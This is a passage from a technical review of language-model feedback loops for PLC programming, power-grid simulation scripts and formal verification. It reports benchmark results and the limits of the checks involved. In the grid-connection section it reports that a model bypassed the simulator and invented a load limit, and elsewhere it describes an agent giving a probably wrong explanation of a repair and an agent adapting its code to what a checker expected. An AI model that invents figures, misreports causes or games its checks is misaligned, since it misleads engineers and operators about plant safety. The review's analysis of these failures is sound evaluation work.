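| Result of a check on an output | No checks in the loop | Full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23.1% | 54.1% |
| Program did not build or run | 33.4% | 3.3% |
| Output missing | 41.3% | 18.2% |
| Wrong value in normal operation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Wrong value when an input exceeded its limits | 1.2% | 17.3% |

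Wrong values became more common mainly because far more programs ran and produced outputs that could be observed. But the share of observable outputs with wrong values also rose, from 8% to 31%.

Most of the wrong values appeared when an input went beyond its limits, which is when protective logic has to work. The score also left out outputs whose names suggested an alarm or a fault, so it gives little information about whether the alarms worked.

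Timers are another gap in formal verification. Tu and colleagues ran PLCverif with nuXmv on 1,293 programs that SemaPLC had delivered, 32 of which contained an on-delay timer, which switches its output on only after a set time. All 174 properties of those 32 programs were inconclusive, mostly because the tool could not handle the property or translate the program. The study counts inconclusive results as failures, so they don't inflate the pass rate, but an engineer still has no formal evidence about a rule such as "close the valve if pressure stays high for five seconds". The runtime test can cover such a rule only in the scenarios it runs. Newer model checkers may do better, including one that *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) presents as a successor to PLCverif.

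PLC engineers revised 53 of the benchmark's 117 formal tasks, which came from Agents4PLC, after finding wrong constants, duplicate properties, contradictory properties that every program fails, and properties that every program passes. All four systems were scored on the corrected tasks, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. But since nearly half the tasks in a research benchmark had faults, the properties written for a new plant are likely to contain some too.

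### Tests by other researchers

Two studies by other teams found much weaker results. Chen and colleagues ran SemaPLC's published software with GPT-4o on their 301 tasks, using an adapter and a limit of 12 model calls per task. Without repairs, 31.9% of the programs were correct in every scan. One repair per check raised this to 45.9%. A second repair fixed three programs but broke three others, so the percentage stayed the same.

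A single draft from GPT-4o was correct on 72.8% of the same tasks, so the loop did worse than no loop at all. The adapter and the call limit may explain some of this, and GPT-4o is an old model. The results for the gate are more informative:

| Final program | Gate accepted it | Gate did not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69 | 69 |
| Wrong | 6 | 157 |

The gate accepted 6 of the 163 faulty programs, a false-acceptance rate of 3.7%, which is close to the rates of the best checkers in VerifierBench. Because so many programs were faulty to begin with, those 6 made up 8% of the 75 accepted programs. The gate also failed to accept half of the correct programs. It rejected 42 outright, and the other 27 had no complete or up-to-date verdict.

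In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected the generated programs to a simulated plant, where a motor command takes time to move the machine and the sensors respond to the actual positions of the machine and the workpiece. They adapted all four loops to this simulator and ran them with GPT-5.5 on 100 tasks under a total of 473 operating conditions. The token figures come from a separate run on 18 tasks.

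| Method | Task completed | Runs with a safety violation | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, no loop | 61.1% | 19% | 11,500 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 19% | 48,300 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 18% | 73,100 |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 16% | 31,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 19% | 523,900 |

None of the loops completed a clearly different share of tasks from the single draft, and most had about as many safety violations. SemaPLC used about 45 times as many tokens as the single draft. Its lead with GPT-5.5 was already small in its developers' own test, which makes the lack of a clear difference here less surprising.

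The programs for 89 of the 100 tasks passed SemaPLC's own compile and runtime checks. In the simulated plant, these programs completed the task in 58% of runs and broke a safety rule in 20%. One likely reason the checks missed these failures is that the runtime check forces the inputs to fixed values. The sensors then don't respond to what the program does, so the check can miss faults in how the program and machine interact.

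A program from the Agents4PLC loop passed a formal check but failed in a simulated plant. A gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor called X22 switched on once the receiver had the workpiece. The model took X22 to mean that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for X22 before opening the gripper. The model made the same mistake in the properties it wrote for the formal check. The program passed because the check let X22 take any value at any time. In the simulated plant, X22 could switch on only after the release, so the gripper never opened.

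This was the only program to fail in the plant among the 11 whose properties the Agents4PLC loop had fully verified. The other ten completed their tasks under every condition, and none of the 11 broke a safety rule. These results are encouraging, but formal checks ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks, and the tasks whose checks finished may have been easier.

Tasks in which several jobs share equipment were the hardest. GPT-5.5 without a loop completed about 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 25% of the hard ones. The simulator has not been compared with measurements from real machines, and each loop was run only once per task. Kim and colleagues had to rebuild parts of some systems, so the original versions might perform better.

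### Vendor tools and reports from the field

Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R all sell assistants that write PLC code inside their engineering software, but there is little public evidence of how reliable they are. Kersting and Benndorf (2026) note in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* that these products lack controlled evaluation datasets. The paper also describes Spec2Control, a research system that draws control diagrams from written plant descriptions using ABB's function blocks. Its developers report that it connected 98.6% of the control strategies correctly in 65 test cases, but correctly connected controls may still behave improperly in a running plant.

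The best field figure for SemaPLC comes from the companies that built it, which report an average saving of 45% in PLC development time across several internal projects. Tu and colleagues describe no control group and don't count the faults that engineers found later. They also quote an engineer whose team finished an urgent customer program in one day, but the team had not yet tried the program on site at the time of the quote. They say that plant-specific tests and commissioning led by engineers must follow. Safety controllers have stricter rules.

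Kersting and Benndorf, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, tried a more cautious design on a real machine that sorts metal discs by colour. Their assistant has the plant's signal list, variable names and existing code. It can explain or write code on request, but an engineer has to start each compilation and confirm each transfer to the controller. They have shown it can run the machine but have not yet measured how often its programs are correct.

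Although the model had all those documents, the engineers still had to tell it where the disc magazines stood, which sensor value meant a magazine was loaded, and in what order the discs passed the actuators.

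## How well do these loops work for power-grid studies and operating plans?

Engineers test changes to a power grid in a simulator before anyone makes them, so a feedback loop can run the study scripts that a language model writes. The simulator returns voltages and power flows, which give much more information about a problem than a compiler error does, but these results apply only to the case that the script set up.

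### What a grid study checks

A grid model consists of *buses*, the junctions where lines, loads and generating units (the machines that produce power) connect. A *power flow* calculation starts from what each unit produces and each load draws, and works out the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. At each bus i, the power fed in must equal the power that leaves along the lines:

P_i = V_i × Σ_j V_j [G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)]

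Here P_i is the net power fed in at bus i, V is the voltage, θ is the phase angle (the timing of the alternating voltage), and G and B describe the electrical properties of the network. A second set of equations covers reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage. The solver starts from a guess and adjusts it until the equations balance almost exactly. If they never balance, the calculation "does not converge" and gives no usable result.

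The study then compares the results with limits. Voltage must typically stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, which on a 110-kilovolt grid means 104.5 to 115.5 kilovolts. No line may carry more than its rating, because an overloaded line overheats.

The grid must also keep working after losing any one element, such as a line or a generating unit. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, and each loss they test is a *contingency*. Suppose a town draws 90 megawatts (MW) through two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW. Ignoring power lost in the lines, each is 45% loaded. If one fails, the other carries all 90 MW, which is within its rating. If the town drew 120 MW, each line would be only 60% loaded in normal operation, but if one failed, the other would be loaded to 120%.

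### Why a solver has to do the arithmetic

Language models are bad at solving these equations on their own. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 data for standard test networks, randomly changing the loads and unit settings so that it could not recall published solutions. Its line flows were off by an average of 3 MW on the 14-bus network and 99 MW on the 118-bus network. When the same model used pandapower, an open-source grid simulator, the average error was below 0.003 MW on every network.

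Operating plans have the same problem. Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-4o to schedule electric-car charging at a site with a 50-kilowatt limit, and its schedules peaked at 77 kilowatts on average. They cost less than an optimiser's ($95 a day compared with $101), but only because they left far more of the requested energy undelivered. When GPT-4o could call the optimiser, it reproduced the optimiser's results on all 20 test days. In *PS-HalluBench* (2026), ten models without tools answered 39% of 200 power-system questions correctly, and checking constraints was among their weakest areas.

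Rojas and colleagues propose that a system should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. The language model still interprets the request, sets up the case and explains the result, and it can make mistakes at each step.

### A feedback loop for simulation scripts

Jia, Cui and Hug (2024), in *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations*, built an early loop for writing simulation scripts. They tested it on MATPOWER, a long-established toolkit, and Daline, which came out too late to be in the models' training data. The loop has three modules:

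1. **Retrieval.** A model splits the request into functions to call and options to set, then looks up each one. The documents include an expert-reviewed list that links every option to the functions that use it.
2. **Reasoning.** Another model call follows worked examples to identify the functions, learn their syntax, extract the option values and write the script.
3. **Error feedback.** The system runs the script. After an error, the model receives the failing code, the error message, some hints and the earlier attempts. The system also searches the documents again, using the error report as the query.

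The loop stops when a script runs without an error, or after three attempts on Daline and five on MATPOWER. Human experts marked the scripts for 69 tasks. A script got full marks if it met every requirement, half marks if it also contained unnecessary settings, and none if it missed a requirement. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 93.13% on Daline and 96.85% on MATPOWER. ChatGPT with GPT-4o, o1-preview and a fine-tuned GPT-4o all scored below 30% on complex tasks.

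These scores average the marks over all permitted attempts, so they are not exactly the share of tasks solved. A Daline task that the system solved on its second attempt counts as 67%.

Removing parts of the system shows how much depended on giving the model the right documentation and examples:

| Version, tested on Daline with GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|
| Model with error feedback but no documentation | 0% |
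| Model with ordinary document search | 31.4% |
| System without step-by-step worked examples | 65.2% |
| System without the list of options | 81.4% |
| Full system | 93.1% |

The clearest measure of how much error feedback helps is the difference between the first and last attempts. In a separate Daline test with a later version of GPT-4o, the full system's score rose from 91.2% to 97.1%, equivalent to two more of the 34 tasks. The fine-tuned model gained the equivalent of one task, and GPT-4o alone stayed at zero. Some of these gains may come from having another try, since the test did not include new drafts written without error feedback for comparison.

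How well error feedback works also depends on how precise the simulator's error messages are. A reduced version of the system that received less precise messages scored 78.4% and barely improved after its first attempt. When Jia and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts, some of the simpler versions were still using invalid option names after the last one. Others stopped early because their scripts ran, even though a required setting was missing. The researchers acknowledge that even the full system can accept such a script, because it checks only whether the run produces errors.

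Later work has tested many more models. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, used 2,000 pandapower tasks, each with one correct value. Their workflow supplies the documentation that a request is likely to need, then allows up to three repairs. It raised accuracy by 32–56 percentage points over a single unassisted draft for all four commercial models and every open model with at least 7 billion parameters. This gain reflects the combined effect of documentation, feedback and extra attempts. The workflow also relies on a signal that a script has run but returned a wrong value, which an engineer doing a new study may not have. *Agentic Application in Power Grid Static Analysis* (2026) describes a system that feeds back both runtime errors and inconsistencies in meaning, and reports 82% accuracy for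 its MATPOWER code.

### Repairing a network after a line is lost

A loop can also use the simulator to plan corrective actions. Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent, in which GPT-4o inspects a simulated network, changes it, reruns the power flow and checks the limits again. It can adjust generating units, switch equipment, or cut load. In one example, a user asks it to disconnect the line between buses 2 and 3:

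1. The agent saves a copy of the network, disconnects the line and runs the power flow. Bus 5 is at 1.070 times nominal voltage and bus 7 at 1.090, both above the limit of 1.05.
2. It lowers the voltage setpoints of two generating units, the values they try to hold, to 1.05.
3. It reruns the power flow, which converges with no voltage violations, and reports the network as repaired.

The agent also reports that losing the line caused the high voltages, which is probably wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, a power flow on the standard 14-bus network with every line in service gives the same voltages at buses 5 and 7 as the outage example. If both examples use that network, as the matching values suggest, the problem existed before the outage. The simulator confirmed that the repair worked, but nothing checked the agent's explanation. An operator who believed it might restore the line and return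 the setpoints to their old values, and the high voltages would return.

Rojas and colleagues tested the agent on 13 scenarios in each of three networks. The baseline chose one action without access to the simulator. The researchers counted a network as repaired only if a new power flow converged without violations, so a false claim of success did not count.

| Network | Repaired by baseline | Repaired by GridDebugAgent | Violations left by baseline | Violations left by GridDebugAgent |
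|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 36 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| 30 buses | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 122 of 128 | 67 of 128 |
| 57 buses | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 317 of 321 | 162 of 321 |
| All | 3 of 39 | 17 of 39 | 475 of 497 | 237 of 497 |

The loop clearly did better than a single blind action, but the agent could take up to 50 steps and the baseline only one, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from feedback rather than extra actions. The repair rate fell as the networks grew, partly because the agent ran out of steps, and real transmission grids can have thousands of buses. A model newer than GPT-4o might do better. The repair rate also doesn't reflect how disruptive a repair is, so a plan that cut power to many customers would count the same as one that changed two setpoints.

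### When the agent learns what the checker expects

*PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes power-flow studies for the Python toolkit ANDES. Each test scenario is a conversation with three requests, such as running a base case, raising a load and then removing a line, and earlier changes must stay in force. The evaluation scores the code's format, its use of ANDES, whether it keeps earlier changes, whether it runs, whether its values match the expected ones to within 0.0001, and whether it produces any requested plot. A separate program calculates the expected values. A scenario passes only with full marks on all three requests.

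On 100 scenarios, the base model passed none and a fine-tuned version passed 58. When it could retrieve the ANDES manual, code examples and network details, PFAgent passed all 100. Documentation also helped in tests by Jia and colleagues, although they attribute their high scores to several parts working together. PFAgent also has a repair loop, in which a separate model fixes and reruns a failed script until it runs without error, but the experiments don't measure the loop's effect.

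PFAgent also uses a slower kind of feedback, matching failures from testing to known causes and adding rules to the prompts for later sessions. On a set of 164 scenarios, this raised the pass rate from 61% to 100% without retraining the model. But the average score was already 99.14 out of 100 before the update. Nearly all the failures came from contingency tasks in which the agent's code was valid but did not match the patterns that the checker looked for.

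These were mostly false rejections, so the new rules seem to have taught the agent to write code in the form the checker expected. The 100% came from rerunning the same 164 scenarios, so it doesn't show how well the rules work on new requests. The researchers advise finding out whether a failure comes from the model, the workflow or the checker before changing anything. Correcting the checker would be a more direct fix for false rejections.

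### Connection studies and invented numbers

Before a solar farm or data centre connects to the grid, engineers study its effects. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that runs such studies from a plain-language request. It first checks a power flow against normal limits, then tests the loss of single elements against wider emergency limits, which allow voltages from 0.90 to 1.10 and line loading up to 110%. For sources that connect through power electronics, such as solar farms, it can also simulate a short circuit and screen for a weak connection point. The simulation results determine whether the agent recommends approval, and the language model writes the explanation.

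During development, DeepSeek-R1 bypassed the simulator. When someone asked how much load bus 14 of a 118-bus network could take, it answered about 127 MW without running anything. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. Shamseldein added three protections:

- The prompt forbids specific values for the network that did not come from a simulation.
- Questions about capacity go straight to a search tool, which tries different loads until it finds the largest one that passes.
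- A scanner adds a warning if an answer contains numbers such as "50 MW" and no analysis tool ran in that turn.

The test of these protections was inconclusive. With the last two switched off, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 still used the search tool for all eight capacity questions and invented nothing, so there were no errors for the protections to prevent. Also, once an analysis tool has run, the scanner does not trace each number back to the tool's output, so it can miss a misquoted result.

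Grid-Mind passed 49 of 56 scenarios in its self-correction set, where a model turns failures into short lessons for later prompts. Half of each score depended on choosing the right action, 35% on the content of the answer and 15% on its format. A separate run with the lessons frozen passed 55 of the 56, but the lessons were developed on those same scenarios. These results suggest that the agent can follow the steps of a study. They are weaker evidence that its recommendations are right, because Shamseldein has not compared its numbers with utility-grade reference studies on large, realistic networks.

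### A script that runs cleanly and answers the wrong question

Suppose a 60 MW data centre wants to connect to the town with two 100 MW lines. The engineer asks whether the grid will still meet the N-1 rule. A model writes this script, shown here in simplified form:

```
for line in lines:
    switch_off(line)
    run_power_flow()
    record_highest_loading()
    switch_on(line)

add_load("Town", 60)
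run_power_flow()
record_highest_loading()
```

All three power flows converge. The highest loading is 90%, so the script reports no violations and the loop stops. But the script tests the line failures before it adds the data centre:

| Demand | Both lines in service | One line lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 MW, without the data centre | 45% | 90% (tested) |
| 150 MW, with the data centre | 75% (tested) | **150% (not tested)** |

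The script never runs the case the engineer asked about, in which the remaining line would carry one and a half times its rating. Moving `add_load` to the top fixes this fault. Error feedback could not have found it because the script raised no error. A small network like this one is a useful test because an engineer can work out the right answer by hand and compare it with the script's.

A script can also report a correct number without having done the right study. Wu and colleagues examined outputs that had passed the numerical check under both their full workflow and plain repair. Engineering review confirmed that the script had performed the requested analysis in 88% of cases with the full workflow, but only 66% with plain repair. This mismatch could occur on the 14-bus network if buses 5 and 7 have the same voltages with or without the line between buses 2 and 3. A script that failed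 to remove the line would still report the right voltages for those buses. On another network, the same script could miss a dangerous voltage drop.

### What the simulator leaves unchecked

A correct simulator can confirm that the modelled network meets the script's limits in the cases the script runs. This guarantee is useful, much like the one VAL gives for a plan, but it depends on several choices made beforehand.

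The network model may be wrong. For example, if crews have taken a line out for maintenance but the model still includes it, every run will overstate what the grid can carry. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026), a review, also lists missing data, unit errors, different software versions and omitted constraints as reasons why results fail or change. Retrying with the same data repeats these errors.

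The script may also test the wrong contingencies. On a small network, a computer can simulate the failure of each line on its own, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with network size. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find the 20 most severe of 1,035 double failures on a 39-bus network, but let them simulate only 80. GPT-5.5 used all 80 simulations without procedural errors and found 30% of the 20 on average. Random choice found 8%, while a simple rule that ranked pairs by how heavily loaded their lines were before the failures found 52%. GPT-5.5 had access to that ranking as a tool.

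GPT-5.5 backed every failure it reported with a simulation, but its list left out most of the worst ones. Mylonas and colleagues call a conclusion *false-safe* if it treats a dangerous case as safe without supporting calculations. The benchmark used a simplified power flow that ignores voltage limits, so it tests the choice of cases rather than the quality of a full security study.

A power flow describes a steady state and cannot show whether the grid would reach that state after a fault. In the seconds after a line fails, generators can fall out of step with one another even if the final voltages would have been acceptable. Grid-Mind's optional fault simulation covers some of this behavior, but Shamseldein describes its pass criteria as screening rules that do not replace a utility's own stability studies.

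By default, Grid-Mind rejects a project at the N-1 stage only if it causes a new failure. If losing one line already overloads another to 115%, a project that raises the overload to 130% could still pass. An optional setting catches such cases, but someone who knows the local planning rules has to decide whether to use it.

### Do any of these systems act on a live grid?

None of these systems acted on a live grid in its published tests. They wrote scripts for simulators or changed simulated networks, mostly standard test cases. GridDebugAgent's repairs, for example, changed settings in pandapower. Rojas and colleagues list real-time control as an open problem. Grid-Mind is designed to pass a case to a person if the solver fails, information is missing, or it can't trace a number to a simulation.

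Grid operators are trying AI in planning and administration. PJM, which runs a large part of the grid in the eastern United States, uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review connection applications, for example by checking proof that a developer controls the proposed site (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, rules out autonomous operation of the grid and expects AI to give human operators better information. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the utility Duke Energy is also using AI to speed up parts of the connection process.

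Other projects are closer to the studies described above. The Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). The US Department of Energy is funding tools for connection studies and for supporting operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). These projects may not use language models or self-checking loops.

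Poor records are one obstacle to wider use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. PFAgent solves part of this problem by saving the code, output and repair history of each session. The review of AI researchers in power systems recommends also keeping failed and abandoned runs, because a record of only successes makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

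## What can formal verification add, and what does it leave unchecked?

A simulation covers only the cases that somebody runs. Formal verification covers every case that a mathematical model of the program allows. Suppose a plant has the rule that a valve must never be open while its pump is off. A language model writes these two lines, which the PLC runs in every scan:

```
valve := open_request AND pump;
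pump  := run_request;
```

The pump starts off and the valve starts closed. The program passes a test that holds both requests steady for a few scans and then checks the outputs.

### Model checking and deductive proof

*Model checking* searches the states that a program can reach. This program remembers only whether the pump is on and whether the valve is open, and the two requests have four combinations in each scan. From the starting state, every combination leaves the valve closed, but some switch the pump on. From there, one combination breaks the rule:

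| Scan | Run request | Open request | Valve after the scan | Pump after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Closed | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | **Open** | **Off** |

A sequence like this is called a *counterexample*. In scan 2, the first line still reads the pump's value from scan 1, and the second line then switches the pump off. Swapping the lines fixes the fault. The search then finds three reachable states, none of which breaks the rule, so the rule holds for every possible sequence of requests.

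A *deductive proof* follows the logic of the code instead of listing states. After the swap, the last line sets the valve to `open_request AND pump`. If the pump is off, this is false and the valve is closed. The argument doesn't depend on the state before the scan, so it would also work for a program with billions of states. In larger programs, however, someone usually has to supply intermediate facts to complete the proof.

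Most programs have too many states to list. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) surveys a model checker that Cordeiro helped to create, and describes how such tools handle these programs. *Bounded model checking* turns the question of whether the rule can break within k steps into a formula, and any solution is a counterexample. *k-induction* extends the result to runs of any length by also showing that if the rule has held for k steps, it holds in the next one.

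### From a counterexample to a repair

A counterexample gives the model the exact inputs that break a rule, even if no engineer thought to test them. For the valve, the repair prompt could contain the rule, the two scans in the table, and a diagnosis: "Line 1 used the pump's value from the previous scan. Calculate the pump first."

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind, called FORGE, for Java programs that control robots:

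1. People write numbered requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java in stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic.
2. FORGE compiles the code, checks that some piece of code claims to implement each requirement, and rejects Java constructs that the next step can't translate.
3. Conversion programs extract formal models from the Java. One is a state machine, which lists the robot's operating modes and the conditions for moving between them.
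4. Three verifiers check the models. Dafny proves that each transition meets its *contract*, a statement of what must hold before and after it. FDR4 searches the state machine's behaviour, and the proof assistant Isabelle proves properties of its transition rules.
5. A script turns each failure into a correction that refers to the Java code, and the model edits the program. The loop ends when every check passes.

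Each verifier catches defects that the other two miss:

| Defect | Verifier that catches it | Correction sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A transition breaks its contract | Dafny | Make it depend on a distinguishing event |
| A mode responds to no event, so the robot is stuck | FDR4 | Add a way out of the mode |
| The program cycles internally without waiting for an event | FDR4 | Make a transition in the cycle wait for one |
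| No transition rule covers a state | Isabelle | Add an idle step |
| An update breaks a condition that must always hold | Isabelle | Change the update |

With the full loop, all 15 runs on three robot controllers passed every check within two or three rounds. None of 30 single drafts passed every check. In another 15 runs, the model received compiler and translation errors but not the verifiers' results, and every finished program failed at least one verifier.

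The result for single drafts is weak evidence about control logic, because all ten drafts for one robot failed to compile and all ten for another contained a name that clashed with a reserved word in the verifiers' languages. The runs without verifier feedback are better evidence, but they stopped as soon as the code compiled and translated, in five cases after one draft. The experiment also had no condition in which the model wrote fresh drafts until the verifiers accepted one, so it doesn't show that the corrections work better than trying again.

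The programs are small, with 221 to 618 lines of Java and 3 to 13 operating modes. FORGE also derives the Dafny contracts from the generated Java. If the model writes a stopping distance of 30 cm where the requirement is 50 cm, the contract can contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements check finds missing code but not incorrect code.

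Code may also have to be adapted to the verifier before it passes. One robot program had an empty final mode. This was harmless in Java, but Isabelle could not complete the proof, so the model was told to add an idle step.

### What a model checker can prove about PLC programs

Engineers write many interlocks as *ladder diagrams*, which draw the logic as a circuit of contacts and coils. *ESBMC-PLC*, a paper from October 2026, describes a tool that translates these diagrams for the ESBMC model checker. It updates the line of work that includes *ESBMC-PLC+*, the proposed successor to PLCverif. The researchers ran it on 241 benchmark programs:

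| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved safe | 127 |
| Violation found | 90 |
| Safe only if a calculation never overflows | 7 |
| Refused, because the tool doesn't support a feature | 17 |

None of these verdicts conflicts with the benchmark's labels, but the researchers had corrected one label after the tool contradicted it. PLCverif, using the model checker NuSMV, agreed on all 207 programs in the comparison. The median run took 0.03 seconds, so a loop could repeat the check after every edit.

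The researchers wrote 217 of the benchmark's programs themselves, so it is not a sample of industrial code. Of 413 programs by other people on GitHub, mostly teaching and hobby projects, the tool accepted only 28%.

ESBMC-PLC also can't prove some rules that are true. Suppose two counters count the same pulses up to the same limit, so their outputs always agree. The induction step includes states in which the counts differ, although the program can never reach them. From such a state the outputs can disagree, so the tool returns "unknown". NuSMV computes which states are reachable and proves the rule. When the researchers gave one counter a different limit, ESBMC-PLC found the fault every time.

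With extra facts about timers, the tool proved exact deadlines for single timers set to as long as 20 seconds. SemaPLC's formal checks were inconclusive on this kind of rule, though they covered Structured Text rather than ladder diagrams. The tool can handle chains of timers only within a limited number of scans.

### Errors between the proof and the plant

A program with a valid proof can still behave incorrectly in the plant if the specification is wrong, the translation from code to model is wrong, the verifier has a bug, or the device behaves differently from the model.

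A translation error can go unnoticed because the verifier gives a normal-looking verdict on the wrong program. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *K-ESBMC*, tested an earlier ESBMC-PLC translation for such errors. They wrote an independent interpreter for ladder diagrams and confirmed that its timers and counters matched the code run by OpenPLC, an open-source controller system. The interpreter and the verifier agreed on 10 of 13 programs. All three disagreements came from errors in how the verifier handled timers.

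One of these programs controls a stairwell light. A timer keeps the light on for 20 seconds after a motion sensor detects someone, but the rule allows the light only while the sensor is active or a manual switch is on, so the program breaks the rule whenever someone leaves the stairs. The verifier had skipped the timer, so the light never came on in its model, and it reported the program as safe. In a traffic-light program, the verifier let the timer outputs take any value and reported two conflicting green lights, which the real program can't produce.

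The October version models the timer and finds the stairwell violation. It also compares one scan of its translation with the C code that the MATIEC compiler generates from the same diagram. Of 229 programs, 210 matched, 13 differed because of how the tool treats one input on user-written blocks, and six never reached the comparison. This is a strong check, but one scan can't expose every timer error, and a mistake present in both translations would go undetected. Wei and colleagues have not yet shown that FORGE's models have the same meaning as the Java code they come from.

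Verifiers can also be wrong. *ESBMC-PLC* mentions a past bug in ESBMC's k-induction that produced a wrong verdict, and a case in which another verifier, 2LS, reported ten programs as safe despite their known violations. Running two unrelated verifiers reduces this risk, and safety standards have their own rules for qualifying such tools.

A proof that a program is correct may not hold on the device that runs it if the proof assumes a different integer size. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a tank alarm that must sound at 80% full. The level sensor reports 0 to 1,023, and the program multiplies the reading by 100 before converting it to a percentage. With 32-bit integers, the alarm is provably correct. But an Arduino Uno uses 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767. At a reading of 898, the tank is 88% full, but the product of 89,800 wraps round to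 24,264, so the program calculates a level of 23% and the alarm doesn't sound.

Checking for overflow without modelling the sensor produces false alarms. On 123 programs written by other people, the verifier reported 54 overflows, all false, because they required readings such as −32,764 that the sensor hardware can't produce. Limiting inputs to 0 to 1,023 removed all 54 false alarms, but the verifier then classified those programs as "unknown" rather than "safe", and only 32 of the 123 had a proof. The researchers haven't tested the programs on physical boards.

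An assumed input range can hide a fault. If a verifier limited readings from the level sensor in the earlier pump example to their normal range, it would never check the reading that signals a broken cable.

Timing assumptions matter in the same way. In one ESBMC-PLC test, a single scan that took 40 milliseconds instead of 10 raised a proved response limit from 50 milliseconds to 80.

### When the proof certifies the wrong thing

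The valve rule at the start of this section is too weak to serve as a specification. Here are three programs and three rules they might have to meet:

| Program | Valve never open while the pump is off | Valve opens on request if the pump is on | Pump runs on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pump := run_request; valve := open_request AND pump;` | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| `pump := run_request; valve := FALSE;` | Holds | **Fails** | Holds |
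| `pump := FALSE; valve := open_request AND pump;` | Holds | Holds | **Fails** |

The first rule alone would let a loop deliver a program whose valve never opens. The third program also meets the second rule, but only *vacuously*, meaning that the rule never applies because the pump never runs. If a model wrote only the first two rules as its specification, it could prove that this useless program meets them.

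An error in translating a program into a formal model can make every rule vacuous. *ESBMC-PLC+* describes a traffic-light program whose timer an earlier tool left out of the model. The orange light therefore stayed off in the model, and every rule about the lights held automatically.

A specification can also be too strong. The stairwell light is supposed to stay on after the person has passed the sensor, so the counterexample reveals an error in the rule, not the program. A repair loop that changed the program to satisfy the rule might remove the timer and leave people in the dark. It is better to check how long the light can stay on after the last movement.

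*ESBMC-PLC+* describes another case, in which motor A runs first and motor B takes over after a delay. One rule forbids the motors from running together, and another forbids B from running without A. The tool found a violation of the second rule, and the paper presents this as a real safety defect. But together the rules forbid B from ever running, so no program that switches from A to B can satisfy both.

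A model that writes both the program and the specification can make the same mistake in both, and the faulty program then passes its formal check. This happened with the gripper program that Kim and colleagues tested.

Human-written rules can miss many faults too. Dantas and colleagues planted faults in two benchmark programs, for example by reversing a contact or dropping a condition. The supplied safety rules caught 11 of the 40 faults that changed the program's behaviour, or 27%. The researchers designed rules to observe each feature of a second set of programs, and these caught 32 of 73, or 44%. Not every missed fault is dangerous. For example, a valve that stays closed too often doesn't break a rule about when it may open. Even so, passing these rules is weak evidence that the whole program is correct.

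### Finding a weak specification

The simplest method is to check that the situation a rule describes can occur. A model checker would test the valve's second rule by searching for a state in which the pump is on and someone requests the valve. It would find none in the third program, so it could report that the rule holds vacuously. ESBMC-PLC ran this check on 207 rules and found two vacuous ones. One concerned a fault signal that could never switch on, and the other a second pump that never ran. FORGE's audit checks only for proof obligations that amount to "true".

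A second method looks for a wrong program that still meets the specification. The tool described in *DafnyCert* (2026) makes small changes to a program and keeps any altered version that meets the specification, then searches for a permitted input on which the original and the altered version give different outputs. For the valve's first rule, the tool could find `valve := FALSE` and an input with both requests on. This would show that the rule allows different outputs for the same input, and an engineer could decide whether the difference matters.

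When software has a known bug, the code from before the fix can be used to test whether a specification rejects a wrong program. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues, requires each specification to reject this code and accept the project's own fix. The specifications rejected all 1,709 pre-fix versions. *SWE-Proof* warns against requiring a specification to reject every random change to the code, because this would also rule out sound specifications.

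Some tests of a specification need no program. *SpecRL* (2026) asks a language model for plausible wrong outputs and measures the share that the specification rejects. In one of its examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. It therefore accepts 100 as the largest of 3 and 7, and rejects −2, the right answer for −5 and −2. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a similar test that runs before the model writes any code, so discarding a bad specification wastes little work.

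Having one model write the specification and another write the program can expose a misreading that they don't share, but only if the second model works out the rule for itself. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes an audit that looks for programs that just call the first model's formal rule. Such a program always passes verification, so passing is no evidence that the two models understood the request the same way.

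All these methods compare a specification with examples, alternative programs or another reading of the same request. They can't supply a requirement that is missing from all of those.

### Has the bottleneck moved to specifications?

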